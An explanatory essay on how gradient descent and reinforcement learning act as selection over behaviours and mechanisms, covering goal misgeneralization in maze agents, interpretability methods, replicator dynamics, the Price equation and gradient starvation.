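# Gradient descent as selection over behaviours, and what it implies about the inside of trained networks

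## Training, mechanisms and how they are observed

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Engineers specify an objective and let an automatic procedure set the parameters, as *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) describes. The usual procedure is gradient descent, which changes every parameter by small amounts in whichever direction improves the network's score on the objective. Parts of the computation that already help the score tend to grow stronger, so one can describe gradient descent as selection over behaviours. Researchers disagree about what the finished network contains.

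Suppose a developer trains an agent on mazes whose walls differ every time but whose exit is always in the top right corner, and after training the agent always gets out. It may have learned to go up and to the right wherever the walls permit, with a few extra rules for backing out of dead ends. It may instead have learned to recognise the exit and head for it, or to plan a route before moving. Each of these would earn a perfect score in every training maze, so the score can't show which one the agent learned. Where the agent is heading is also a separate question from whether it gets there by rules of thumb or by planning ahead, since an agent that plans routes could be planning them to the corner rather than to the exit.

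Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a navigation task of this kind in 2019, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues built it with a mouse as the agent and a piece of cheese instead of the exit. The mouse still headed for the corner after they moved the cheese.

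High scores on varied mazes do not identify a method either. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) describes a test of whether language models that accept images could find the shortest path through a pictured maze. GPT-5.5 solved 96% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%, but they did so by turning the picture into a grid of text and then listing paths step by step in writing, and they gave up when the path was too long for their token budget. Their written reasoning showed the method. The maze-walking agent writes nothing down, so evidence about its method has to come from its behaviour in altered mazes or from its internal computation.

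### Loss, gradient and one update step

The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training examples. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each parameter. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone increased slightly. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size, or learning rate.

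Suppose a maze agent has only two parameters, a and b. It rates each possible move by the formula s = a·c + b·e, where c is 1 if the move leads towards the top right corner and 0 otherwise, and e is 1 if the move leads towards the exit and 0 otherwise. A good move should get a rating of 1, and the loss is (s − 1)². The parameters start at a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. In a training maze, a good move leads towards both the corner and the exit, so c and e are both 1, the rating is 0.3 and the loss is 0.49. The derivative with respect to a is 2(s − 1)c = −1.4, and the derivative with respect to b is the same. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update adds 0.14 to each parameter. This raises a to 0.34, b to 0.24 and the rating to 0.58, and the loss falls to about 0.18.

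Further steps bring the loss almost to zero at a = 0.55 and b = 0.45, since every step adds the same amount to both parameters and so keeps the gap between them at 0.1. Then someone moves the exit to the bottom left. A step towards the corner now gets a rating of 0.55, a step towards the exit gets 0.45, and the agent walks to the corner. If the starting values had been swapped, training would have ended at the same loss, but the agent would have walked to the exit. The training data never separated the two features, so the starting values determined where the agent went.

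Unlike this toy, real networks take raw pixels or text as input, so quantities like "towards the exit" are available only if earlier layers have learned to compute them. Langosco's maze network has 3.5 million parameters in 15 convolutional layers, and how readily training finds one feature rather than another depends on far more than the toy's two starting values.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

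The first and largest stage of a language model's training, called pretraining, consists of predicting text. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss at that position falls from 1.39 to 0.69. The text supplies the right answer at every position, so each token yields a correction.

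In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and a reward function assigns a number to what happened, without supplying a correct answer. In the cheese maze, the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese. Policy-gradient methods, including Langosco's training algorithm, then raise the probability of the sampled actions in proportion to the reward that followed. Only actions that the agent tried can become more likely in this way. A single reward at the end of a walk also credits every move along the way, including any detour that contributed nothing. Otherwise, training works as it does in pretraining, by computing a gradient, taking a small step and repeating this many times. Developers now commonly apply reinforcement learning to language models after pretraining, so it starts from whatever pretraining has left in the network.

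### Mechanisms and circuits

As a network processes an input, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. A mechanism is a part of this computation through which some feature of the input influences the output. In the toy agent, the term a·c is one mechanism and b·e is another. Researchers call a mechanism a circuit once they have located it in the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats the whole network as a graph of nodes joined by weighted edges and defines a circuit as the smallest subgraph responsible for a given task.

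A well-studied circuit in language models completes repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, it raises the probability of C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains how this works in a two-layer model built only from attention heads. These are the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A head in the first layer writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries information about the B before it. A head in the second layer, working at the final B, finds that position and copies its token, C, to the output. The circuit works for any tokens, including sequences that never occurred in training.

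Most circuits are less tidy. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features as directions in the space of activations, which are weighted combinations of many neurons.

### What each tool can show

How much researchers can conclude from a result depends on whether their tool only reads a network's activations or changes them and records what happens to the output.

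A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. For a maze solver, the probe targets in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) include whether a cell is a dead end, whether it lies on the shortest route and how far it is from the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, recovered the agent's distance to its goal in a grid world with an average error of about three steps.

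Such a result shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the network uses it. The probe may have picked up something merely correlated with the property. In the maze agent's training mazes, for example, the distance to the exit equals the distance to the corner, so neither a probe fitted on those mazes nor the training score can separate the two. The information may also be left over from earlier processing, with no effect on later layers. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from speech models. In the top layers of a model tuned to identify speakers, probes could still read off phonetic information, yet phonetic features accounted for a negligible share of what those layers represented.

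Another risk with flexible probes is that a classifier with enough capacity can learn to compute the property itself or fit noise. The standard safeguard is a control task, in which the same kind of probe has to learn arbitrary labels. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a two-layer probe on an object-colour task ranked the right answer in its top ten 82 to 88% of the time across six models, but its control did at least as well, scoring 88 to 99%. A linear probe's failure does not prove that a property is absent, either. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear ones did.

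Activation patching is a causal intervention in which researchers run a network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and measure the change in the output. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this to the cheese-maze agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In a layer about halfway through the network, they found 11 channels out of 128 whose activations tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing these with activations from a maze where the cheese lay elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the decisive junction in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the replacements came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. The difference is good evidence that the channels influence behaviour through the position of the cheese, and the 11% suggests that they also carry other information. Patching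 does not show that researchers have found the whole mechanism. Moving the actual cheese still steered the agent more strongly than editing all 11 channels, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they did not identify.

Ablation removes a component, typically by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and tests whether the behaviour persists. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They identified 59 channels that appeared to store the future paths of the boxes and the player. Erasing what those channels carried over from the previous step cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the smaller drop might have been due to erasing fewer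 channels, they also tested a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the rate by 41.3%.

An ablation that leaves behaviour unchanged is harder to interpret than one that changes it, because a second pathway may perform the same function. Barez and colleagues caution that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and say that one usually explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

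Researchers can also test a probe by intervening on the network. They can subtract the direction the probe reads from the activations and see whether behaviour gets worse, or push the activations along that direction and see whether behaviour changes accordingly. Taufeeque and colleagues compared two edits of the second kind in the Sokoban network. Edits along the directions that earlier probes had found for the player's movement produced the intended change of move in 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% for edits to the player-movement channels. Both figures are low partly because those channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box. The probes had read real information, but from a place where edits had much less effect on the action.

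The logit lens is specific to language models. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of them, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and a final matrix converts that vector into a score for each token. The logit lens applies this matrix to the vector at an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if computation stopped there. In a twelve-layer model given A B C A B, for instance, C might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end. Like a probe, the lens only observes, so it cannot show whether later steps use the candidates it reveals. It also misses information that intermediate layers hold in a different format from the last layer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* checked 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens could read the answer in 61 of them, more elaborate decoders recovered it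 in another 6, and no method tried could read it in the remaining 5. One of those decoders, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. The newer Jacobian lens instead estimates how an activation affects the model's output at the current and later positions, which makes it better suited to detecting preparation for words further ahead.

Researchers use sparse features to try to find the right units of description before testing anything. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing. A transcoder applies the same idea to a step of computation, learning to reproduce a block's output from its input using sparse features. Researchers can then replace the original blocks with transcoders and draw a graph of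 which features contributed to which on a given prompt.

These graphs are the most detailed pictures of language models now available, but they describe a substitute model. Barez and colleagues report that when transcoder reconstructions replaced an 18-layer model's own blocks, its top prediction matched the original's on only about half of prompts. Researchers can make the match exact for a single prompt, but only by adding correction terms and freezing the attention patterns, which the graph then leaves unexplained. Dictionaries from two training runs on the same data also often share fewer than half their features. These graphs are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test by intervening on the original model.

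### Two readings of a trained network

Researchers have used these tools to try to decide between two accounts of what training produces. The first is that a trained network is a patchwork of heuristics. A heuristic is a simple rule that maps a local pattern in the input to an output without working out consequences, such as "if the way up is open, go up". A patchwork, or "bag of heuristics", consists of many such rules, each active in its own contexts, which together produce behaviour that looks competent. On this account, the maze agent has no internal representation of a route, and it should do worse in mazes unlike those it was trained on.

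The second account is that training on a hard enough task produces a network that plans coherently towards a goal. The network represents later steps and their consequences, and chooses its present output accordingly. Often the claim is also that the network searches internally, generating several candidate plans and comparing them, though researchers disagree about what counts as search. A planner should cope with new walls, but it would also pursue a mistaken goal as competently as the intended one.

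One network may contain both planning and heuristics. The Sokoban network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which is hard to describe as anything but planning, yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that some of its other channels hold state for move-selection heuristics. Mini and colleagues concluded that the maze agent pursues several goals depending on the layout, the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. Such a mixture would be easy to misjudge. For example, if an agent traced a route whenever the exit was close and otherwise drifted up and to the right, it would look like a planner in any test that used only nearby exits.

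## In what sense gradient descent selects

To say that gradient descent selects is to claim that something becomes more common or more influential during training because it improves the score. A case small enough to solve by hand makes this claim precise and shows how training differs from natural selection.

### Two behaviours and one parameter

Suppose an agent chooses between behaviour A and behaviour B, taking A with probability p. One parameter, x, sets this probability through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. On average A earns D more reward than B, so the expected reward is B's average reward plus pD.

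The derivative of p with respect to x is p(1 − p), so the gradient of expected reward is p(1 − p)D. If training moves x smoothly along this gradient, x rises at the rate p(1 − p)D. Since p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as x, p rises at the rate p²(1 − p)²D.

Evolutionary biologists use the replicator equation to describe competition between types in a population. A type's share grows at a rate equal to the share multiplied by the type's advantage over the population average. Here A beats the average by (1 − p)D, so the equation gives a rate of p(1 − p)D. Both this equation and the policy gradient eventually bring A, the better behaviour, to 100%, but at different speeds. With p = 0.01 and D = 0.5, p rises at about 0.00005 per unit of time under the policy gradient and about 0.005 under the replicator equation, a hundred times as fast.

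The natural gradient removes the discrepancy. It measures the size of a step by the change in the agent's probabilities instead of its parameters. For this agent, that means dividing the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, p(1 − p). Now x rises at the constant rate D, and p rises at the rate p(1 − p)D, exactly as in the replicator equation.

The natural gradient reproduces the replicator equation for any number of actions. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) showed that the ordinary policy gradient multiplies the update to each action's score by that action's probability, a factor absent from the score updates that produce the replicator equation. Their set-up gives every action its own score, which doubles the rate in the two-behaviour case because A's score rises while B's falls. They proposed an algorithm that removes the extra factor with a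 one-line change, which skips the gradient through the conversion of scores into probabilities.

### Rare behaviours and sampled rewards

The extra factor matters most when the better behaviour starts out rare. With D = 0.5, the policy gradient takes about 216 units of time to bring A from 1% to 50%, and the replicator equation takes about 9. If A starts at 0.1%, the policy gradient takes about 2,026 and the replicator equation about 14.

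A behaviour that training has suppressed is also rare, so it returns slowly when it becomes useful again. Hennes and colleagues showed this with a coin-matching game in which the learner gains a point for matching its opponent's choice and loses one otherwise. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. When they gave the learner a third option that always loses, the policy gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stayed constant for Hedge, a discrete-time equivalent of the replicator equation. By the time the opponent switched, the policy-gradient learner was playing tails so rarely that its score for tails barely changed.

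These figures assume plain gradient steps. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each parameter's step using the sizes of its recent gradients, so the hundredfold gap may not hold in a real training run.

Real training also has to estimate D from samples. Each time the agent acts, x changes by the learning rate times the reward received, multiplied by (1 − p) if it took A and by −p if it took B. On average, x changes by p(1 − p)D times the learning rate. Developers usually subtract a typical reward from the reward received before making the update, so that a worse-than-usual result makes the action less likely.

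A behaviour that the agent never tries therefore gets no direct reinforcement, however good it would have been. With p = 0.01, a batch of 64 attempts has a 53% chance of containing no A. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 attempts. An untried behaviour can still become more likely indirectly, when training penalises the alternatives or changes parameters that it shares with them.

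In this calculation the reward is only a multiplier. The sampled action sets the direction of the step, and the reward changes its length or reverses it. The update doesn't require the network to represent reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner starts from this point in his essay "Reward is not the optimization target".

Switching to the replicator version does not simply solve the problem of rare behaviours, because that version also learns from samples. An action that occurs once in a hundred attempts needs an update a hundred times as large to make up for its rarity. In the policy gradient, the extra factor of p cancels this correction. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the replicator version keeps the correction, which gives its updates a higher variance. The factor that slows the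 growth of rare behaviours in the policy gradient therefore also makes training steadier.

The starting probabilities also matter when two behaviours are equally good. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealised agent that draws one of several fixed policies at random and learns only how often to draw each. They proved that policies earning less than the maximum reward die out, and that when two policies both earn the maximum, the ratio of the more common one's probability to the other's keeps growing.

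For example, suppose behaviours A and B earn the same reward and C earns less, and their starting shares are 2%, 1% and 97%. By the time policy-gradient training has cut C to just under 4%, A has about 93% and B has under 4%. The replicator equation would have kept A at exactly twice B. Ordinary policy-gradient training therefore depends more on the starting point than natural selection does in its textbook form, and the fact that a behaviour ends up dominant is weak evidence that it earned more reward than the alternatives.

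### When the data supply the answer

In supervised learning, which includes the pretraining of language models, the training data include the correct output. If that output is A, the loss is −ln p and x rises at the rate 1 − p, so p rises at the rate p(1 − p)². The factor of p now appears once instead of twice, because the network can be corrected towards A without having produced it.

| Training rule | Rate of change of p | Rate at p = 0.01, D = 0.5 | Time from 1% to 50% |
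|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | p²(1 − p)²D | 0.00005 | 216 |
| Replicator equation, natural gradient | p(1 − p)D | 0.005 | 9 |
| Supervised learning, A always right | p(1 − p)² (no D) | 0.0098 | 6 |

Even if p is one in a million, the supervised push on x is almost at its maximum. Pretraining can therefore teach the network behaviours it would almost never have produced by itself, whereas reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only after the network produces it.

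Supervised learning and reinforcement learning also end at different points. Supervised learning matches the frequencies in its data. If A is the right continuation in 30% of otherwise identical cases, the average push on x is 0.3 − p, and training stops when p reaches 0.3. In reinforcement learning, a reward that favours A even slightly keeps pushing until A is nearly certain. In this respect it is more like natural selection, in which a type with a steady advantage eventually takes over the population.

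### From behaviours to mechanisms

The discussion so far has covered only changes in probabilities. According to the selection picture, training also raises the influence of each mechanism inside the network in proportion to its immediate gain, which is the improvement that strengthening it slightly would bring at the current parameters. Whether this is true depends on how the parameters determine each mechanism's strength.

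In the maze agent of the previous section, every step strengthened the corner and exit mechanisms by the same amount, so the gap between them stayed the same and training ended with strengths of 0.55 and 0.45. Now suppose that each mechanism runs through two layers and its strength is the product of two equal weights. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the strength grows at a rate of twice its current value times the immediate gain. Like a population, it grows in proportion to its size. From the same starting strengths of 0.2 and 0.1, the corner mechanism stays twice as strong as the exit mechanism, and training ends at 0.67 and 0.33.

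There is a general formula behind both cases. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the strengths of the mechanisms, and suppose that the loss depends on the parameters only through them. Under small gradient steps, strength sᵢ changes at the rate

dsᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ gⱼ,

where gⱼ is the immediate gain of mechanism j. To obtain Kᵢⱼ, take the derivatives of sᵢ and sⱼ with respect to each parameter, multiply them together and add up the products over all parameters. The term Kᵢᵢ measures how readily small parameter changes alter mechanism i. The terms with i ≠ j are zero when two mechanisms depend on separate parameters and can be positive or negative when they share some.

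The selection picture is exact only if those shared terms are zero, and even then each mechanism has its own ratio of growth rate to gain, which changes during training. With shared parameters, a harmful mechanism can grow. Suppose mechanism 1 has an immediate gain of 1 and mechanism 2 a gain of −0.2, and let K be 1 for each mechanism with itself and 0.5 between the two. Mechanism 2 then strengthens at the rate 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3, although weakening mechanism 2 alone would improve the network's score at that moment.

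Biologists know this effect from breeding, where selection on one trait shifts others that vary with it. Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, has used the parallel to put natural selection and learning algorithms into one notation. His starting point is the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ).

Here θ is the trait and w is relative fitness, the factor by which a type's share grows. The covariance, which biologists call selection, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The other part, transmission, covers changes in the trait between parent and offspring.

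The two-behaviour agent fits this scheme if one treats its possible actions as the population. Let θ be 1 for A and 0 for B, and let the rewards be 1 and 0.5. At p = 0.01 the average reward is 0.505, so A's relative fitness is 1/0.505, or about 1.98. The covariance between relative fitness and θ is about 0.0098, so one generation raises A's share from 1% to 1.98%. Transmission contributes nothing because θ does not change when an action is copied.

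In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) rewrites the selection term as a matrix multiplied by a vector of slopes. The slopes measure how performance depends on each trait, and the matrix determines how far a given slope moves each trait. In a breeding population, the matrix holds the variances and covariances of the traits. In natural gradient descent it is the inverse of the Fisher information, and in plain gradient descent it is a constant, so all parameters respond equally. Other terms cover noise and influences such as momentum, which carries over part of the optimiser's previous steps. The formula for mechanism strengths has the same form, with K as the matrix and the immediate gains as the slopes.

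Frank calls his law a universal mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It holds for any process whose change one can divide this way, so it isn't evidence that gradient descent favours any particular kind of mechanism. It does help locate the disagreement. Two processes with identical slopes can produce different results because their matrices differ, and in a neural network the matrix depends on the architecture and the current parameters.

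### Comparison with natural selection

The most obvious difference between evolution and gradient descent is that evolution acts on a population, while a training run usually has one network. *Price's equation made clear* defines selection as the part of evolutionary change that comes from shifting frequencies, and transmission as everything else. With only one network, no frequencies can shift, so the Price equation's covariance term, which represents selection, is zero and the whole of each update counts as transmission. By this definition, gradient descent is more like a parent altering its single offspring than like selection.

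The members of the population can be behaviours instead of networks. Researchers studying animal behaviour took this approach before machine-learning researchers took up the question. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes models by McDowell and by Baum that treat the behavioural alternatives of a single organism as analogous to the members of a population. When a pigeon pecks a key and receives food, pecking becomes more frequent relative to the bird's other behaviours. *Behavioral selection in structured populations* applies the Price equation by treating each individual as its own offspring and replacing evolutionary fitness with a statistical predictor of it.

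The competing alternatives are easy to see in a model that Barzdukas and colleagues made by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small open language model, on 1,500 transcripts written in the style of two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B. Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model opened its replies as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

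Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to questions with label A then raised Alice's share to almost 100%. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero. Training on label B instead favoured Bob. The model had been able to answer questions with either label, so its failure came from a change in which character it expressed. Its final accuracy with label A was also close to the original Gemma model's 65%, as one would expect if training had mostly reweighted existing policies and left each one largely unchanged.

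The experiment shows that selection among policies can happen in a real network, but Barzdukas and colleagues built the policies into the network and labelled them. They describe the construction as deliberately simple and artificial. In an ordinary network, nobody knows in advance whether the behaviour divides into separate policies, and training may change any such policies as well as reweight them.

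Having only one network also limits what training can discover. Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, contrast gradient descent, which follows one path to one solution, with evolutionary search over a population. They evolved activation patterns for an image classifier, keeping the best candidates in each generation, averaging pairs of them and adding random noise. Larger populations and more generations found better patterns, and separate runs found different ones. They then trained networks to reproduce the winning patterns. These networks came close to the accuracy of ordinary training but developed differently during training. Since they also had a different training target, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from having a population.

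Another difference is that genetic mutations arise without regard to whether they will help, while a gradient step goes in the direction that locally improves the score fastest. In principle, this matters less when the changes are tiny. If one makes tiny random changes to a network and keeps or rejects each according to its effect on the loss, the parameters move on average in the same direction as a gradient step, with added noise. This equivalence fails for larger changes, because testing a mutation shows its actual effect, including any curvature in the loss, while the gradient gives only the slope.

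In practice, gradient descent is much more efficient than selection among random mutations. A random direction in the space of the cheese-maze network's 3.5 million parameters typically has only about 1/1,900 of its length along the gradient. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss, and it obtains the derivative for every parameter in a single pass. A weight that has no effect on the output gets a derivative of zero, whereas a useless gene can spread because it sits beside a useful one, since an organism's reproductive success is one number for its whole genome.

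Reinforcement learning brings some of this hitchhiking back. Backpropagation computes how each weight affected the probability of each action, but not which actions led to the reward, so training also strengthens the weights that produced a needless detour. Over many episodes the direct route should replace the detour, if the agent samples both often enough.

### The unit of selection

The update rule acts on parameters, so the single weight is the most literal candidate for the thing selected. But the same weight may help or harm depending on the other weights, and the derivative of the loss with respect to it can change sign as they change. A gene's effect also depends on other genes, but a gene appears in many combinations across a population, so selection can average over them. In a single training run, a weight appears with only one set of other weights at a time.

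Behaviour is the natural unit of selection if one looks at what receives the reward, since two agents that always act the same way earn the same reward. But the gradient also depends on what is inside the agents, so they can still learn differently. In the two-layer version of the maze agent, a strong corner mechanism and a weak exit mechanism produce the same moves in training as a weak corner mechanism and a strong exit mechanism, but the next update strengthens different parts of the network.

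A mechanism lies between these levels. It can persist through many updates, and its influence can rise or fall as a whole. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) use such a unit, the cognitive pattern, which they define as a computation within the AI that influences its actions. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions counterfactually depend on it across many contexts, and a pattern is selected when it gains influence. One of their examples is a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing it earns a high reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuit.

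With this definition, researchers can in principle measure a mechanism's influence by ablating it and recording how the action probabilities change. The boundaries between mechanisms are less clear. Two researchers could divide the same network into different sets of mechanisms, each set with its own strengths and gains, and the update would be the same either way. A division is better when the shared terms Kᵢⱼ are smaller, because each mechanism's growth then depends mostly on its own usefulness. A trained network may not have a division that makes these terms small.

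Mallen and Shlegeris use their unit to predict a system's motivations from the behaviour each candidate motivation would cause and the selection that would follow. They can therefore compare candidates without knowing how any of them would work inside the network. But *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model abstracts away or ignores more concrete ways motivations can arise.

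For language models that reason in writing before they answer, another unit of selection is the reasoning pattern, such as checking a result by a second method. The model samples its reasoning word by word, so a reasoning pattern, like behaviour A, has a probability of occurring and an average reward when it does. *Physics of RL* models reward-seeking reasoning this way, with added terms for transfer between training environments. The network does not sample circuits, however. A circuit operates on every input that activates it, and its growth follows the formula for mechanism strengths.

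### How far the word "selection" fits

The word "selection" fits best for reinforcement learning on sampled behaviours. Variants have different probabilities, the environment scores them, and the better ones become more common. With only two behaviours, the policy gradient follows the replicator equation except in speed. With three or more, its extra factor can also change which behaviours gain on which, as in the example of A, B and C. In either case, that factor makes it unusually hard for rare variants to spread. Like natural selection, the policy gradient gives a change no credit for a benefit that would appear only after several further changes.

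The case for calling gradient descent selection is weaker for circuits, and for supervised learning generally. No step draws one circuit from a pool and discards another, and the gradient can rewrite a mechanism as easily as strengthen it. Mechanisms do still compete to reduce the same error. As the corner mechanism in the maze agent brings the rating closer to 1, there is less error left for the exit mechanism to correct, so its immediate gain also shrinks. The outcome of this competition depends on starting strengths and shared parameters as well as usefulness. Finding a strong mechanism in a trained network therefore doesn't show that the mechanism itself improved the score, much less that it was the best one available.

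## Why shallow mechanisms tend to be learned first

The formula for mechanism strengths leaves open which mechanisms have the largest immediate gain early in training. Many researchers expect these to be shallow rules such as "go up and to the right". The argument has four premises:

1. Each update follows the slope of the loss at the present parameters, with no credit for later benefits.
2. Training therefore strengthens each mechanism according to its immediate gain.
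3. A shallow rule improves the score as soon as it has any influence. A mechanism whose parts pay only together improves it very little until all the parts are partly in place.
4. Once a shallow rule has removed the error, little gradient is left to build its rivals.

If all four premises are true, a network learns shallow rules first, and it may never learn anything deeper on a task that shallow rules can solve. The premise about slopes holds for gradient descent generally, since momentum and adaptive step sizes use only past and present gradients. The premise about immediate gain is only roughly right, because a mechanism's growth also depends on its current strength and on the parameters it shares with other mechanisms. The other two premises are about shallow rules and vanishing error, and the effect of vanishing error is easier to calculate.

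### Two pathways to the same answer

Suppose the maze agent must output 1 for a good move and −1 for a bad one. Its corner feature is 1 for good moves and −1 for bad ones, and its exit feature is 0.5 for good moves and −0.5 for bad ones. The features are equally reliable, but the exit feature is half as large. As in the earlier two-layer version of the agent, the strength of each pathway is the product of two weights. The strengths are u for the corner and v for the exit, and both start at 0.001.

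The output for a good move is u + 0.5v, which leaves an error of E = 1 − u − 0.5v. If the two weights within each pathway are equal and the loss is E²/2, small gradient steps give

du/dt = 2uE and dv/dt = vE.

The corner pathway's proportional growth rate is twice the exit pathway's, however large the error is. By the time the exit pathway has grown tenfold, the corner pathway has grown a hundredfold. When the error reaches zero, u is 0.984 and v is 0.031, so the corner supplies about 98% of the output.

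Trained alone, the exit pathway could also have learned the task, but more slowly. It would have brought the output halfway to its target in 7.6 units of time, compared with 3.5 for the corner pathway alone. When the two were trained together, the error that drove the exit pathway's growth disappeared too soon. If someone moves the exit to the bottom left after training, the agent rates a step towards it at −0.97, almost the lowest rating possible.

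The size of this effect depends on the number of weights in each pathway and on the starting strength:

| Weights in each pathway | Corner's share of output, starting strengths 0.001 | Corner's share of output, starting strengths 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 78% |
| 2 | 98% | 85% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 88% |

Growth feeds on itself only in pathways with more than one weight, and a smaller start gives the faster pathway longer to pull ahead.

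The example uses squared error, which can reach zero. Language models train on cross-entropy, which always leaves some error, so the exit pathway would keep growing. Its share of the output would still shrink, because the corner pathway would keep growing twice as fast relative to its size.

### Strong signals and shared structure

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out this kind of growth for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them, so they can compute only weighted sums of their inputs. They divided the relationship between inputs and correct outputs into independent components, each with its own strength s. Let u be the strength with which the network reproduces a component. In a two-layer network with small, balanced starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, u grows at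 the rate 2u(s − u), so it stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Learning a component takes time proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic factor. A nonlinear network gave similar curves on the same task, although the researchers warned that the match probably depends on the problem.

These components cover different parts of the task. The network still learns the weak ones, though later, if it has enough hidden units, because learning the strong ones does not remove the weak ones' part of the error. The maze agent's two pathways both reduce the same part of the error, and when mechanisms are redundant in this way, the one learned first becomes the only one learned.

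The more general mechanism sometimes has a stronger signal than the shallow rule. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studied networks that receive inputs from several sources and produce outputs through several channels. With 10 sources and 10 output channels, there are 100 routes, and the same mapping from input to output applies to all of them. A network could build a separate pathway for every route or send all of them through one shared hidden layer.

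The shared layer receives gradient from every example, while a separate pathway receives it only from examples that use its route. According to their equations, if training covers every route, the shared hidden layer grows 100 times as fast as a dedicated one of equal strength, and the layers before and after it grow 10 times as fast. The shared solution therefore tends to win what they call a neural race. It also works on routes that never occurred in training.

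In their simulations, sharing began to win reliably when training covered about 40% of the routes. They found a similar threshold with real images, using 1,600 tasks built from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 10,000 from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on untrained routes became nearly perfect once training covered about 40% of all routes. The researchers specified which pathways were active on each example, so the networks did not have to learn the routing. The result still shows that a rule for a special case can lose to a general mechanism simply because it applies too rarely to receive much gradient.

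### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the loss of gradient to rival features, and analysed how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined the term more generally in *Gradient Starvation*. Under their definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to the second.

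They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a two-class task with cross-entropy loss. Their proof assumes a very wide network whose weights barely move, so starvation does not require growth that feeds on itself. The single-weight row of the table above is a mild case.

In one of their experiments, a network with 500 hidden neurons had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and several other standard adjustments did not restore the curved boundary.

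In another experiment, a network had to classify coloured digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so using the digit alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training set and 23.7% on the test set. Colour was the more accurate cue during training, so the fact that the network relied on it is not evidence that training favours shallow rules.

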